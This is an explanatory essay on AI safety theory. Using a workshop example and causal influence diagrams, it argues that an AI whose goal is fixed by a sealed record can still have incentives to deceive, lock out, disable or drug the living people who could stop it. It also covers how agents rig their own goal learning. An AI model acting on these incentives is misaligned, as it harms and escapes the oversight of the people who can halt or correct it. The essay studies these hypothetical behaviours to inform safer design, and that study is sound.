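# Why an AI whose goal it cannot influence may still manipulate or remove people

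## The question: a fixed goal and the people who are still there

Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence tie a system's goal to something the system cannot change, such as a record of people who lived in the past or what a hypothetical person would conclude after thinking for a very long time. The designers want to prevent a capable system from manipulating the people around it into giving it a goal that is easier to satisfy. How such a system would treat the people who are alive while it runs is a separate and less settled question.

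An agent, meaning any system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, might work in a joiner's workshop, where it must carry out the instructions in a letter that the author sealed yesterday. Nothing the agent does today can change what she wrote, but she is still alive, has a key, and can lock the workshop when the job is only half done.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the example of a sealed envelope in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the version on the wiki page *Value learning*, someone writes down a set of values, seals the paper in an envelope, and gives an agent the goal of realising whatever values the paper describes. The workshop example adds that the person who wrote the values is still around.

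The words she wrote are the *defining inputs*, the facts or records that fix the agent's goal. The agent could burn the letter, but that would only destroy evidence of what she wrote, and its goal would stay the same. In another design, the defining inputs might be a scan of a person made before the agent was switched on.

The author appears in the story as two kinds of person. The woman who wrote the letter yesterday is one of the *frozen people*, meaning people as they appear in the goal's definition. They may be past, recorded or hypothetical, and the agent's actions cannot affect them. The woman with the key is one of the *living people*, who exist while the agent acts and whom its actions can affect. For example, the agent can frighten her this afternoon.

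Suppose she means to lock up at five, and the agent needs another hour. It could give her a reason to wait by telling her truthfully that the glue is still wet, and leave the decision to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes how a person whose reasons have failed, and who is unwilling to use coercion or force, might try charm, exaggeration, guilt, or a mood that makes the desired choice seem more fitting than it is. To *manipulate* people is to change what they believe, want or do in order to serve the agent's goal, by means that bypass their informed judgement. The agent would manipulate the author if it invented a burst pipe at her house so that she ran off and forgot the lock.

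To *remove* people is to end their ability to affect the outcome, by disabling, displacing or killing them. Even a mild act can do this. If the agent changes the lock on the workshop door, it ends the author's influence over the letter as completely as if it had poisoned her, so both acts count as removal. Threats don't fit neatly under manipulation or removal. A threat leaves her judgement intact but changes what she has to weigh. If it leaves her with no power over the door, the effect is removal.

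### Utility, and wanting a thing as a means

Most theory about such agents describes a goal with a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that fulfil the goal better. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, describes it as an exact value score for every possible set of circumstances. Saying that an agent "wants" an outcome is shorthand for saying that the outcome gets a high number, and does not imply that the agent feels anything.

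An agent rarely knows for certain what its actions will bring about, so it also needs probabilities. The *expected utility* of an action is the utility of each possible outcome, multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and added up:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is the action, o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is its utility. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest total.

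Say the letter contains instructions for a cabinet. A finished cabinet has utility 10, a bare frame 4, and a heap of broken boards 0. With slow joints, the agent has a 60 per cent chance of finishing and a 40 per cent chance of completing only the frame, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. With quick joints, it has an 80 per cent chance of finishing and a 20 per cent chance of collapse, so the expected utility is 8, and the agent uses quick joints. If it then learns that quick joints collapse half the time, their expected utility drops to 5 and it switches to slow joints. New information changes what the agent does by changing the probabilities, while its utility function stays the same.

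The agent may also be unsure what the goal is, perhaps because the author's handwriting is bad and one word could be "oak" or "ash". *Value learning* summarises a way of handling this that Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011. The agent has a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability based on what the agent has seen so far, and it maximises the expected value across the pool. This agent can revise its opinion about the fixed goal by studying the letter and comparing it with the author's other letters.

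The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of choosing means well. Critics point to unbounded values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. The theory is also an idealisation when used to describe real machines. Petersen thinks nobody can write out an explicit utility function for any but the simplest goals. Paul Christiano, a researcher who has worked on several of the designs at issue, doubts in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* that even a superintelligent system would simply compute the expected utility of each possible action and pick the best. The idealisation is useful because it makes reasons easy to trace. If a change in the world raises the agent's expected utility, the agent has a reason to bring that change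 about.

Those reasons come in two kinds. An agent has a *final* reason to achieve its goal and an *instrumental* reason to do whatever helps achieve it. Petersen's example is a machine whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It mines ore only because ore supplies raw material for paperclips. If mining stopped leading to more paperclips, the machine would stop mining and try something else.

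*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines instrumental goals in causal terms. An agent that maximises *reward*, a numerical score it receives as it acts, has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. Both conditions must hold, so a joiner's agent that would benefit from dry weather has no instrumental goal to change the weather, because it can't.

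Survival is a useful case because people easily read human feeling into it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) points out that designers could build an agent that places no final value on its own survival. Under a fairly wide range of conditions, the agent would still have an instrumental reason to survive, because it could then keep working towards its goal. Bostrom objects to calling such reasons "drives". Most people have a good instrumental reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say that they feel a drive to do it. Similarly, an agent could have an instrumental reason to get the author out of the workshop without any hostility towards her.

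Petersen thinks the line between final and instrumental goals is less sharp than Bostrom makes it. People often start with a vague end, such as happiness, and work out what it amounts to as they go, and it is hard to say whether they are choosing means or discovering their ends. He also raises a dilemma that he traces to David Hume. If an agent revises its final goal by some standard, that standard was its real final goal all along, but if it uses no standard, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing. Petersen's answer is that the overall coherence of the agent's beliefs and goals can serve as the standard. The dilemma matters little in the workshop example, where the agent's final goal is to do what the author wrote and "build an oak cabinet" is its current reading of that. Whether building the cabinet counts as a final or an instrumental goal, the agent's interest in where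 the author's key is remains instrumental.

### Why anyone would seal the letter

Suppose the author had left no letter, and the agent's goal were to satisfy whatever wish she expresses at the end of the day. Because a stool is much easier to build than a cabinet, an agent that maximises expected utility would have a reason to persuade her to ask for a stool, or to get her to say that she never wanted furniture.

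*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses a child asking for career advice as its main example. The child asks one parent and adopts the career that parent recommends as its goal. Banking provides rewards more easily than medicine, so the child scores 10 with the banker's goal and 1 with the doctor's. If the child knows that its mother will answer "banker" and its father "doctor", it asks its mother. By choosing which parent to ask, the child has picked its own goal while appearing to seek guidance.

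They attribute the problem to an agent learning its goal from a person while also pursuing that goal. The person's feedback then becomes something the agent can influence to its advantage. In their example, an algorithm has to ask a user for a password and is rewarded, indirectly, when the user enters the right one, so it has an incentive to give the user the password.

Existing methods of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend, have a version of the same problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) explains that these methods assume people's preferences don't change. In fact preferences do change, and interacting with an AI system may change them, so the methods can reward a system for influencing what its users want. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and finds that each either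 errs towards unwanted influence or is too risk-averse. Everitt and colleagues repeat a hypothesis, which they credit to Stuart Russell, that social media algorithms already affect their users' emotions in order to collect more "likes". It should be treated as a hypothesis until someone shows that the algorithms work that way.

If the goal depends on what the author wrote yesterday in a sealed letter, what she says today can be evidence about the goal but cannot change it. The same is true for the child if its parents are certain to give the same answer. The child may not know that answer, but asking either parent can only reveal it. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* when the goal depends only on facts about the environment and lies outside the agent's control.

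*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, illustrates the difference with an owner who keeps telling an AI which of its actions are "friendly". An AI that values hearing the word has a reason to trick the owner into saying it more often. If the AI instead treats the word as evidence of something it values but can't observe directly, tricking the owner doesn't help, because it only makes the evidence less reliable. One reader objected in the comments that a machine trained on the owner's remarks can't tell the remark from the truth behind it, and that torturing the owner until he says "friendly" would fit the training data just as well. Another replied that the remark makes an action a training example but doesn't make it friendly. That is correct for an agent whose model already separates friendliness from the word, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about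 how to get an agent to have such a model. An AI can have a fixed goal of the workshop kind only if someone has solved this problem.

Someone who sets an agent's goal in a letter may ask for something foolish, and if she later changes her mind, the goal stays the same. *Indirect normativity*, a term that Christiano (2012) takes from Bostrom in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, is an attempt to do better by defining the goal by what people would conclude after ideal reflection, rather than by what they ask for now. On the Arbital page, Christiano defines the utility of a world as how good he would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". As far as he knew, he was the first to specify such a goal precisely without obviously terrible results, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

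The idea predates its name, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" of 2004. Under that proposal, a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and had longer to deliberate. Yudkowsky objected to relying on people's present wishes because people are probably confused, biased and inconsistent. Manipulation raises a separate objection, which is that an agent with an interest in changing those wishes could make them worse, even if they were excellent to begin with. A goal defined by hypothetical reflection is meant to meet both objections, provided the agent cannot affect the facts about people from which the reflection starts.

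The thesis to be tested is that fixing an AI's goal removes one reason to manipulate or remove people but leaves others. The AI no longer has a reason to change what people say or want in order to get a different goal. If the thesis is right, it keeps any reasons it has to deceive, disable or displace living people because they can stop it, hold things it can use, or help or hinder its plans. Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the wider pattern in which very different final goals give agents reasons to use the same few means.

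The thesis is that the agent has a reason to manipulate or remove people, though something else may outweigh it. For example, the person who wrote the goal may have specified that nobody is to come to harm. Or her handwriting may be so bad that the agent does better to keep her within reach, free to talk and inclined to tell it the truth.

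## Goal definitions that the agent cannot influence

Learning a goal and choosing one can look alike, because in both cases an agent starts out unsure of its goal and ends up certain. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, illustrates the difference with a coin that has been tossed but that nobody has looked at yet. Heads gives the agent one goal and tails another. In the workshop, heads could mean a cabinet and tails a stool.

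If the agent looks, it will become certain of one goal, with an even chance of either. If it doesn't look, it still gives each goal a probability of one half. Either way, the expected goal, averaged over what the agent might see, is half cabinet and half stool. But suppose the agent can also set the coin to tails, which makes the expected goal all stool. If the agent can expect to score 9 when its goal is the stool and 5 when its goal is the cabinet, looking is worth 7 on average and setting the coin is worth 9. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore sets the coin.

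Looking at the coin obeys a rule called *conservation of expected evidence*, but setting it does not. Before someone checks a fact, her current belief has to equal the average of the beliefs she might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each is. If she expects the check to make her more confident on average, she should already be more confident.

### Two definitions

Armstrong and colleagues express this mathematically. A *history*, h, is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing its next action, and an *environment* is the rule that produces its next observation. The goal is a *reward function*, R, which scores complete histories and serves as a utility function. A *learning process* is anything that assigns each reward function a probability, P(R | h), given a complete history. This definition is broad enough to include an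 agent that scratches "stool" on the floor and adopts as its goal whatever it finds scratched there.

Reward functions are rules for assigning numbers, so they can be averaged like numbers:

e(h) = Σ P(R | h) × R

A process is *unriggable* if, at every point, the expected value of e(h) is the same for every policy. The agent's plans therefore don't change the mixture of goals it expects to end up with. The coin process is unriggable as long as the agent can only look at the coin.

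For a process to be *uninfluenceable*, there has to be some fixed way of assigning goals to environments, P(R | μ), such that for every history

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here μ runs over the environments the agent considers possible. The history matters only through P(μ | h), the agent's belief about which environment it is in, so the agent's actions can change what it knows about the goal but not the goal itself. An earlier post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, put the idea in terms of time by saying that any doubt about the right reward should come from doubt about the world's initial state.

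Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The agent's beliefs about its environment obey conservation of expected evidence, so under any policy, the average of P(μ | h) over all possible future histories equals the agent's present belief, P(μ). The expected goal is therefore the average of R weighted by P(μ) × P(R | μ), which does not depend on the policy.

### Unriggable processes that the agent can still influence

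The reverse doesn't hold in general. A counterexample is the child who adopts whichever career a parent recommends, if it thinks all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. Asking either parent then gives an even chance of "banker" or "doctor", so the process is unriggable. But in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes the child certain that it should be a banker. So if facts determine the goal, the goal in that world must be banker. By the same reasoning about the father, it must be doctor. No assignment of goals to worlds fits both, so the child's choice of parent partly determines its goal.

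That can be harmful even when the odds are even, as a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues shows. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is normally to win for its own side. Before the toss, the agent can reverse which goal it will get without changing which side it will play. The chance that its goal will be "white wins" is one half either way. But if it reverses the goals, it always ends up wanting its opponent to win, and losing at chess is much easier than winning. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes a related fault in an agent that can either wait for a person to confirm its reward or pick one at random. If the random pick has the same odds as the person's answer, it doesn't change the expected goal, even though the person has had no say in it.

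Cases like these depend on a fine balance in the agent's beliefs. If the child reads in its mother's diary that she will say "banker", but still doesn't know what its father will say, it can guarantee itself the easy career by asking her instead of him. Learning one true fact has then made the process riggable.

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected goals, and so the same best policy, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. According to the introductory post, however, the larger set may have to include "impossible" environments. In the chess case, for example, imagine one world where the coin lands heads if the agent leaves the goals alone and tails if it reverses them, and a second world where the coin does the opposite. Let the goal be "white wins" in the first world and "black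 wins" in the second. The goal now depends only on the world, as the definition requires, but the agent faces the same odds as before, and its best plan is still to reverse the goals and lose on purpose. A designer who wants protection therefore has to check that the goal is fixed by the facts she had in mind, and not just by some facts about the world.

### What rigging can lead to

An agent that gets its goal from living people can rig the result in many ways. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) lists several. The agent could choose which people to ask which questions, wait until they were tired, or use ambiguous words. It could also pick a hypothetical case that gets the answer it wants. For example, people tend to judge diverting a train onto one person differently from pushing someone in front of it, though the two cases are formally quite similar.

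Rigging can even lead the agent to act against every goal it might end up with. Suppose the child's mother is certain to say "banker" and its father "doctor", and asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career is right. The child still asks its mother, because it then scores 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker, compared with 1 as a doctor. Judged by either goal, asking the mother wastes a point. Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if some other policy is guaranteed to do better by every candidate goal. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this when it maximises expected reward. For any riggable process, they show that the best policy does do this under some relabelling of the goals, which changes only which reward goes with which answer, even if it doesn't with the current rewards.

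A general fix is to define the agent's goal using a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with an envelope. If the agent is instructed to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own reward and put it in. But the instruction can instead refer to what the envelope would have contained by then if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put a note in the envelope, but that note is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

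A designer can make any learning process, even one that is easy to rig, impossible for the agent to influence by choosing a default policy. The goal in each environment is then whatever the original process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy, so the agent's actual behaviour does not affect the goal.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the repair on a small grid. The simulated agent could walk to money (10 points for a banker), to a stethoscope (1 point for a doctor) or to either parent, and it lost a tenth of a point for each step. They trained one agent on the ordinary process and another on the counterfactual version, with "go straight to the mother" as the default, which made the mother's answer the correct goal by stipulation. The table shows the score of each agent's best policy.

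| What the agent believes at the start | Ordinary agent, by its own reckoning | Ordinary agent, by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, but on which career is unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

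When the ordinary agent knew that its mother would say "banker", it still walked over to hear her say it, because only her actual answer would set its goal. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and went for the money, because its goal was still half that of a banker until it asked. In both cases, the counterfactual agent used what it already knew and took the direct route.

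The experiment can't show that the mother is the right person to ask. *Learning and manipulating learning* makes the same point with the riddle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. If it immediately asks a guard at random and adopts the answer, it learns a real fact about the world, though half the time the liar will have set its goal. The AI can manipulate the more sensible-sounding procedure, in which it first works out which guard is honest and promises to adopt that guard's answer once it is sure. It then has a reason never to become sure, or to take control of the honest guard and force the convenient answer.

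Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable. To make a process uninfluenceable, designers have to define a great deal in advance, even what counts as "asking" and "a parent". The two designs below are meant to reduce that work by leaving most of the thinking to a person the agent can't reach.

### A person inside a definition

Christiano's 2012 formalisation begins with a mathematical model of a single human brain. The essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the next step as specifying an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. Christiano also gave the imagined person access to powerful computing resources. The agent's utility function is whatever that person comes up with.

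The definition has an answer even if nobody carries out this process. The essay compares that answer to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to calculate. The agent can reason about what the person would probably conclude, much as a mathematician can estimate the number of primes without listing them.

This definition prevents the agent's actions from affecting the person's conclusions. It models her using brain data recorded before the agent started, and her surroundings exist only as part of the specification. Lying to the living woman whose brain supplied the data wouldn't change the model's conclusions, just as teaching children bad arithmetic wouldn't change the number of primes.

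A careless definition could let the agent influence its goal again. If the goal refers to "the brain described in this file", meaning whatever the file contains when the agent reads it, the agent can edit the file to describe a more convenient person. To prevent this, the definition has to contain the data itself or refer to what the scanner originally recorded. Editing the file would then destroy evidence about the goal without changing it.

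### A question swapped in the past

Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, keep the person in the real world and change what she reads. QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval". The interval is a period before the AI's launch when the person sits at a computer that holds the question, a large block of data that Leake and Persson call a *blob*. She stores an answer at the end of the interval.

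The goal depends on what she would have answered to a different question, so the definition first has to pick out the blob. Leake and Persson do this with pairs of short programs. One program splits a complete description of the world at some moment into the blob and everything else, and the other puts the two parts back together. Giving the second program a different blob of the same length produces a description of an altered world. The definition gives more weight to pairs that are simpler and faster, and to pairs whose altered worlds share more of their past with the real one.

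The new blob might contain the text "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the right length. The next step is to follow the altered world forward to the user's answer. A signature calculated from the question and the answer together identifies the genuine answer. Leake and Persson require that the designers have enough computing power to calculate this signature and that the AI does not. They suggest that the calculation might need a quantum computer while the AI runs on ordinary ones.

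The answer is read as a mathematical function that gives every action open to the AI a score between 0 and 1. The user doesn't have to produce that function in one round. Her answer can call the same procedure again, with her notes as the new question. This in effect lets her pass messages to herself at the start of the interval, for as many rounds as she needs. The last step averages the scores over different hypotheses about physics and about where the blobs are. The AI then looks for an action with a high score and takes it. It acts only once, on a fixed set of observations, so it cannot act first and ask for its goal afterwards.

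Here the launched AI cannot influence the interval, because the interval came before the launch. Two more blobs help to date it, one from before the question and one from after the question but before the launch. A condition in Leake and Persson's formula requires the question to come before the second of these blobs. Frightening the user after the launch can't change what she would have typed the day before in reply to a different question.

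This protection is more fragile than Christiano's, because the definition has to find an object in the real world, where somebody could plant a copy. An attacker who made an identical blob elsewhere might be mistaken for the user. To prevent this, Leake and Persson favour the matching world-states closest in time, and for now they rely on the two dating blobs being distinctive enough. Their formula also sets no explicit deadline for the answer. If the user in the altered world never replied, the search could continue until that world had launched its own AI. Only the preference for early matches and the difficulty of forging a signature would then keep that AI from supplying the answer. That AI would be close to a copy of the agent in the real world, and the two would tend to make the same choices, though neither could affect the other.

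### Influence without causation

Suppose that, before writing her letter, the workshop's owner considered how the agent would respond to each possible request. She could tell that it would make a beautiful stool but botch a cabinet, so she asked for a stool. The agent did nothing to her, and she sealed the letter before anyone switched the agent on. But her request still depended on how the agent would behave, and the agent got the easier job because it was disposed to botch cabinets.

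Wei Dai, who has written widely on decision theory, raised this objection in an online discussion of Christiano's proposal. He suggested that an AI might use such non-causal control to make the hypothetical person produce a definition that is easy to maximise. On reflection, he thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever kind of object the person is supposed to produce.

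Whether an agent would exploit this depends on how it makes decisions. An agent that considers only the effects of its actions has no reason to botch a cabinet for the sake of a letter that already exists. Under *updateless decision theory*, which Christiano had in mind in that discussion, an agent chooses its whole policy at once and considers the effects of others predicting that policy. Such an agent could find it worthwhile to adopt a policy of botching cabinets. The theorems of Armstrong and colleagues don't cover this case because they specify the policy and the environment separately. When a person in the environment predicts the policy, the environment depends on it. P(μ) then varies with the policy, and the short proof that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable no longer works.

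A commenter in the same discussion replied that the AI doesn't control the hypothetical person if she doesn't listen to it. People sometimes propose keeping a dangerous AI in a box, but here the person would be in the box and the AI would have to stay outside. The process that defines the goal should take no input and never run a model of the AI. She would already have to avoid running any other dangerous AI inside the process, so the commenter saw no additional problem.

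Christiano answered that once the people inside were powerful enough, they would let the AI in, because that was how they would control it. This follows from how readers understood his construction, in which the process produced a single number, the utility itself, and the AI's task was to make that number high. For the number to depend on what the AI did, somebody inside had to reason about the AI's actions. The commenter then said that the AI was supposed to control the final number but not the people who were still deciding how to calculate it. Dai took Christiano to mean that this restriction was only a safety rule, which those people might drop once they understood enough theory to model the AI safely, and the commenter accepted the point.

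The reply works only as long as the person follows the rule, so it is weaker than the causal closure, which holds whatever she does. She also has some reason to break the rule, since anyone who writes instructions for an agent wants to know how the agent will carry them out. How much the agent could gain depends on how well she can predict it. The workshop's owner could make only a rough guess, but a person with centuries to think and enormous computers could do far better. The time and computing power that should make her judgement wise therefore also expose her to this kind of influence. QACI has the same weakness if the user's rounds of questions go on for long enough. Leake and Persson don't discuss Dai's objection in their formalisation, but they consider combining the scores through a bargaining rule to make threats between different scoring functions harder.

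### People who are not inputs

Even if no influence, causal or otherwise, reaches the frozen person, the agent may still treat living people badly, because both definitions concern only the probabilities of the goals. An agent that is certain from the start that it should make paperclips, and stays certain whatever happens, has an uninfluenceable goal. So does an agent whose only goal is to keep the owner out of her workshop. Koen Holtman, a researcher who works with causal models of agents, has criticised the definition because an agent that satisfies it can still have an incentive to manipulate a person's mind.

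Suppose the workshop's owner will lock up at five unless something stops her, leaving the agent with a bare frame worth 4 instead of a cabinet worth 10. If the agent asks for another hour, there is a 70 per cent chance that she agrees, so the expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. If it changes the lock while she is at lunch, its chance of finishing rises to 95 per cent and the expected utility to 9.7. Neither action changes the letter or the probability of any reading of it, so the agent has no influence over its goal. It will still change the lock unless the letter gives some weight to her keeping her key.

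## Two incentives in one causal diagram

The agent changes the owner's lock because her key affects whether the cabinet gets finished, and because it can stop the key from working. Her letter matters even more to its utility, but the agent cannot change what she wrote. A single causal diagram can show both facts.

A *causal influence diagram* is a causal diagram of an agent's decision. Each node represents a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop. A square marks the agent's decision, a diamond marks its utility, and circles mark everything else. An arrow from a node into the square means that the agent knows that node's value before it decides.

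*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects how many students attend. The format and the attendance both affect how well the students do in a test, and the test results are the lecturer's utility. Illness also affects attendance, but the diagram has no arrow from the decision to illness, because the format doesn't make anyone ill.

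The diagram represents a model with a rule for every node except the decision. Each rule computes its node's value from the nodes that point to it and a random factor specific to that node. Because these factors contain all the randomness, we can hold them fixed and ask what would have happened if one thing had been different.

### The workshop as a diagram

An agent with a fixed goal needs only five nodes. D is its decision. T is the frozen record, which here means what the author wrote and not the sheet of paper. H is what the living people do, S is the outcome of the job, and U is the agent's utility. The arrows are as follows:

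- D → H, because the agent can lock people out, mislead them or help them.
- D → S, because the agent's own work changes the outcome.
- H → S, because people can stop the work or add to it.
- S → U and T → U, because the utility depends on what happened and on the values the author wrote down.

No arrow points to T. A fuller diagram would have an arrow from T to D if the agent has read the letter, and perhaps one from T to H, since the author may act today on what she wrote yesterday. Those arrows lead out of T, so they don't let the agent influence it. The agent's decision affects its utility through two paths, D → S → U and D → H → S → U, and the longer one passes through people.

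Suppose the author has ordered a hundred chairs. Under her letter, each finished chair adds 1 to the agent's score and damage to the building subtracts 5. The agent will finish all hundred if nobody interferes and only ten if people stop the work. It can work openly, or it can first break the locks and bar the doors, which disables the people who might stop it but damages the building.

Whether people interfere depends partly on luck. Imagine a hundred equally likely days. On 80 of them nobody would interfere in any case. On 19, people would stop the work if the doors were open but couldn't get past barred ones. On the remaining day they would stop it either way. The probability of interference is therefore 0.2 if the agent works openly and 0.01 if it bars the doors:

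EU(work openly) = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82

EU(bar the doors) = 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10 − 5 = 94.1

An agent that maximises expected utility bars the doors.

### Gaining from control, and having it

*Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues, defines two separate things that people might mean by an incentive to control something. A node X has positive *value of control* if the agent could do better by setting X, whether or not it has any means of doing so:

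max E(U) < max E(U[X := g])

The left side is the best expected utility the agent can get from its decision alone. The right side is the best it can get if it also chooses a rule, g, that sets X.

Earlier work defined an incentive as value of control. Carey and colleagues object that this definition overstates what drives an agent's behaviour. Under it, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

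An *instrumental control incentive* takes in only the influence that the agent's own decision gives it. Let X(d) be the value that X would have had if the agent had made some other decision, d. Let U[X(d)] be the agent's utility if it makes its best decision and X alone takes that other value. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, the agent can find itself in some situation c where, for some d,

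E(U[X(d)] | c) ≠ E(U | c)

This is a *nested counterfactual*, with one "what if" inside another. In the lecturer's case, one example is the test results if the lecture stayed in the hall but attendance fell to what it would have been online. Nobody could stage that, but the rules of the model still determine the results.

In the workshop, the best decision is to bar the doors and the alternative is to work openly. The test gives H the value it would have had under open work, so people interfere on 20 days in a hundred, and leaves everything else alone, including the broken locks:

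0.8 × (100 − 5) + 0.2 × (10 − 5) = 77

The agent has an instrumental control incentive on H because the two values, 77 and 94.1, differ. The difference of 17.1 is what the agent gains by barring the doors and so changing people's behaviour. Subtracting the 5 for damage leaves 12.1, which is exactly its advantage over working openly, so barring the doors helps with the chairs only by keeping people out.

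Applying the same test to T leaves the expected utility at 94.1. The author wrote T yesterday, so it is the same whether the doors are open or barred, and T(open) equals T. The agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive on T.

However, T does have value of control. If each chair were worth 2 and the charge for damage were still 5, barring the doors would bring in 0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 20 − 5 = 193.2.

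| Node | Expected utility if this node alone takes its open-work value | Instrumental control incentive? | Expected utility if the agent could set this node | Value of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, what people do | 77 | Yes | 100 | Yes |
| S, the outcome | 82 | Yes | 100 | Yes |
| T, the record | 94.1 | No | 193.2 or more | Yes |

An agent needs an incentive on the outcome to have a reason to make chairs, so this incentive is no cause for alarm. The 100 in the first row shows that barred doors have no value in themselves to the agent. If the agent could directly set people's behaviour to "no interference", it would leave the locks intact and save the 5.

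### Reading the incentive off the arrows

*Agent Incentives* also proves a criterion that can be checked without numbers. A diagram *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows, runs from the decision through X to utility. The workshop diagram admits this incentive on H, through the path D → H → S → U, but not on T, because no directed path from D reaches T.

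One half of the proof shows that an incentive requires a path from the decision to X and a path from X to utility. If no path runs from the decision to X, then X(d) is the same as X for every d. If no path runs from X to utility, changing X does not change utility. In both cases, the two sides of the test are equal, so there is no incentive. This holds for every set of rules and probabilities that fits the diagram, so a designer who is sure of the arrows can rule out an incentive without knowing the rules or probabilities.

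For the other half, Carey and colleagues take any diagram that has the path and build a simple model on it. Every node is 0 or 1. Each node along the path copies the one before it, and all the others stay at 0. The agent's utility then equals its decision, so its best decision is 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under the decision 0, that 0 passes along the path and utility falls from 1 to 0. At least one model of the diagram therefore has the incentive, which is all that "admits" means. In another model with the same arrows, people might interfere on the same 20 days whatever the agent did, and the agent would have no incentive to control what they do. A missing path therefore proves that the agent does not have this incentive, but if the path is present, the model's numbers are needed to tell whether it does.

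What the agent does still depends on the payoffs. Suppose the damage reduces the agent's payoff by 20 instead of 5. Barring the doors then has an expected payoff of 79.1 and working openly has one of 82, so the agent works openly. It still has an instrumental control incentive on H, because if people behaved as they would with the doors barred, open work would yield 99.1. The agent leaves people alone because it would lose more from the damage than the 17.1 it would gain by keeping them out. *Agent Incentives* lists as a limitation that the method doesn't compare the strength of different incentives.

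The criterion also does not show which way the agent would want to influence people. If people mostly came into the workshop to bring wood, the path through H would look the same, but the agent would have a reason to keep the doors open for them. The diagram supports the claim that a fixed goal can leave an agent with reasons to influence living people. The further claim that the agent has reasons to remove them requires an argument about the payoffs.

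The criterion for value of control is looser, requiring only a path from X to utility after deleting any arrows that carry information the agent has no use for. *Incentives from a causal perspective* applies both criteria to Mr Jones, who cares about his grass. He would gain from controlling the weather, but none of his decisions affects it. He would gain nothing from controlling his newspaper, because it could affect the grass only by informing his decision, and he can decide equally well without it.

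### The missing arrow

An agent with a sealed letter still cares what the letter contains. The more generous version would be worth another 99.1 to it, which is more than the whole job is worth now. The only reason it doesn't try to get that version is that no arrow runs from D to T. If the designers have overlooked a route, the agent would be willing to give up almost 99.1 to use it.

One reader of *Learning and manipulating learning* commented that a learning process that can't be manipulated sounds like a good goal, but that something that doesn't want to manipulate it sounds better. The first option removes the arrow from D to T. The obvious way to get the second is to remove the arrow from T to U. The letter's contents would then make no difference to the agent's utility, so T would have no value of control, but the agent would also have no reason to read the letter. The arrow from T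 to U makes the record the definition of the goal, so designers who want the goal to come from the record have to keep that arrow.

As a compromise, they could scale the values so that the agent expects the same best score under every letter the author might have written. An agent that knows what its letter contains would then gain nothing from a different one, even though the arrow from T to U is still there. But the scaling has to be right in every situation the agent meets. For example, a delivery of cheap wood that suits stools better than chairs would again make some letters more attractive than others.

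Removing either the arrow from D to T or the arrow from T to U doesn't affect the path through living people. In the first case, the agent still bars the doors to score 94.1. In the second, it pursues whatever its utility still depends on, and people can get in the way of that too.

### A reward for smiles

In a comment under *Learning and manipulating learning*, Koen Holtman objects to uninfluenceability with the example of an agent rewarded for how much its human teacher smiles. Nothing that happens could change that goal, so the learning process is unriggable, but the agent has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes people smile.

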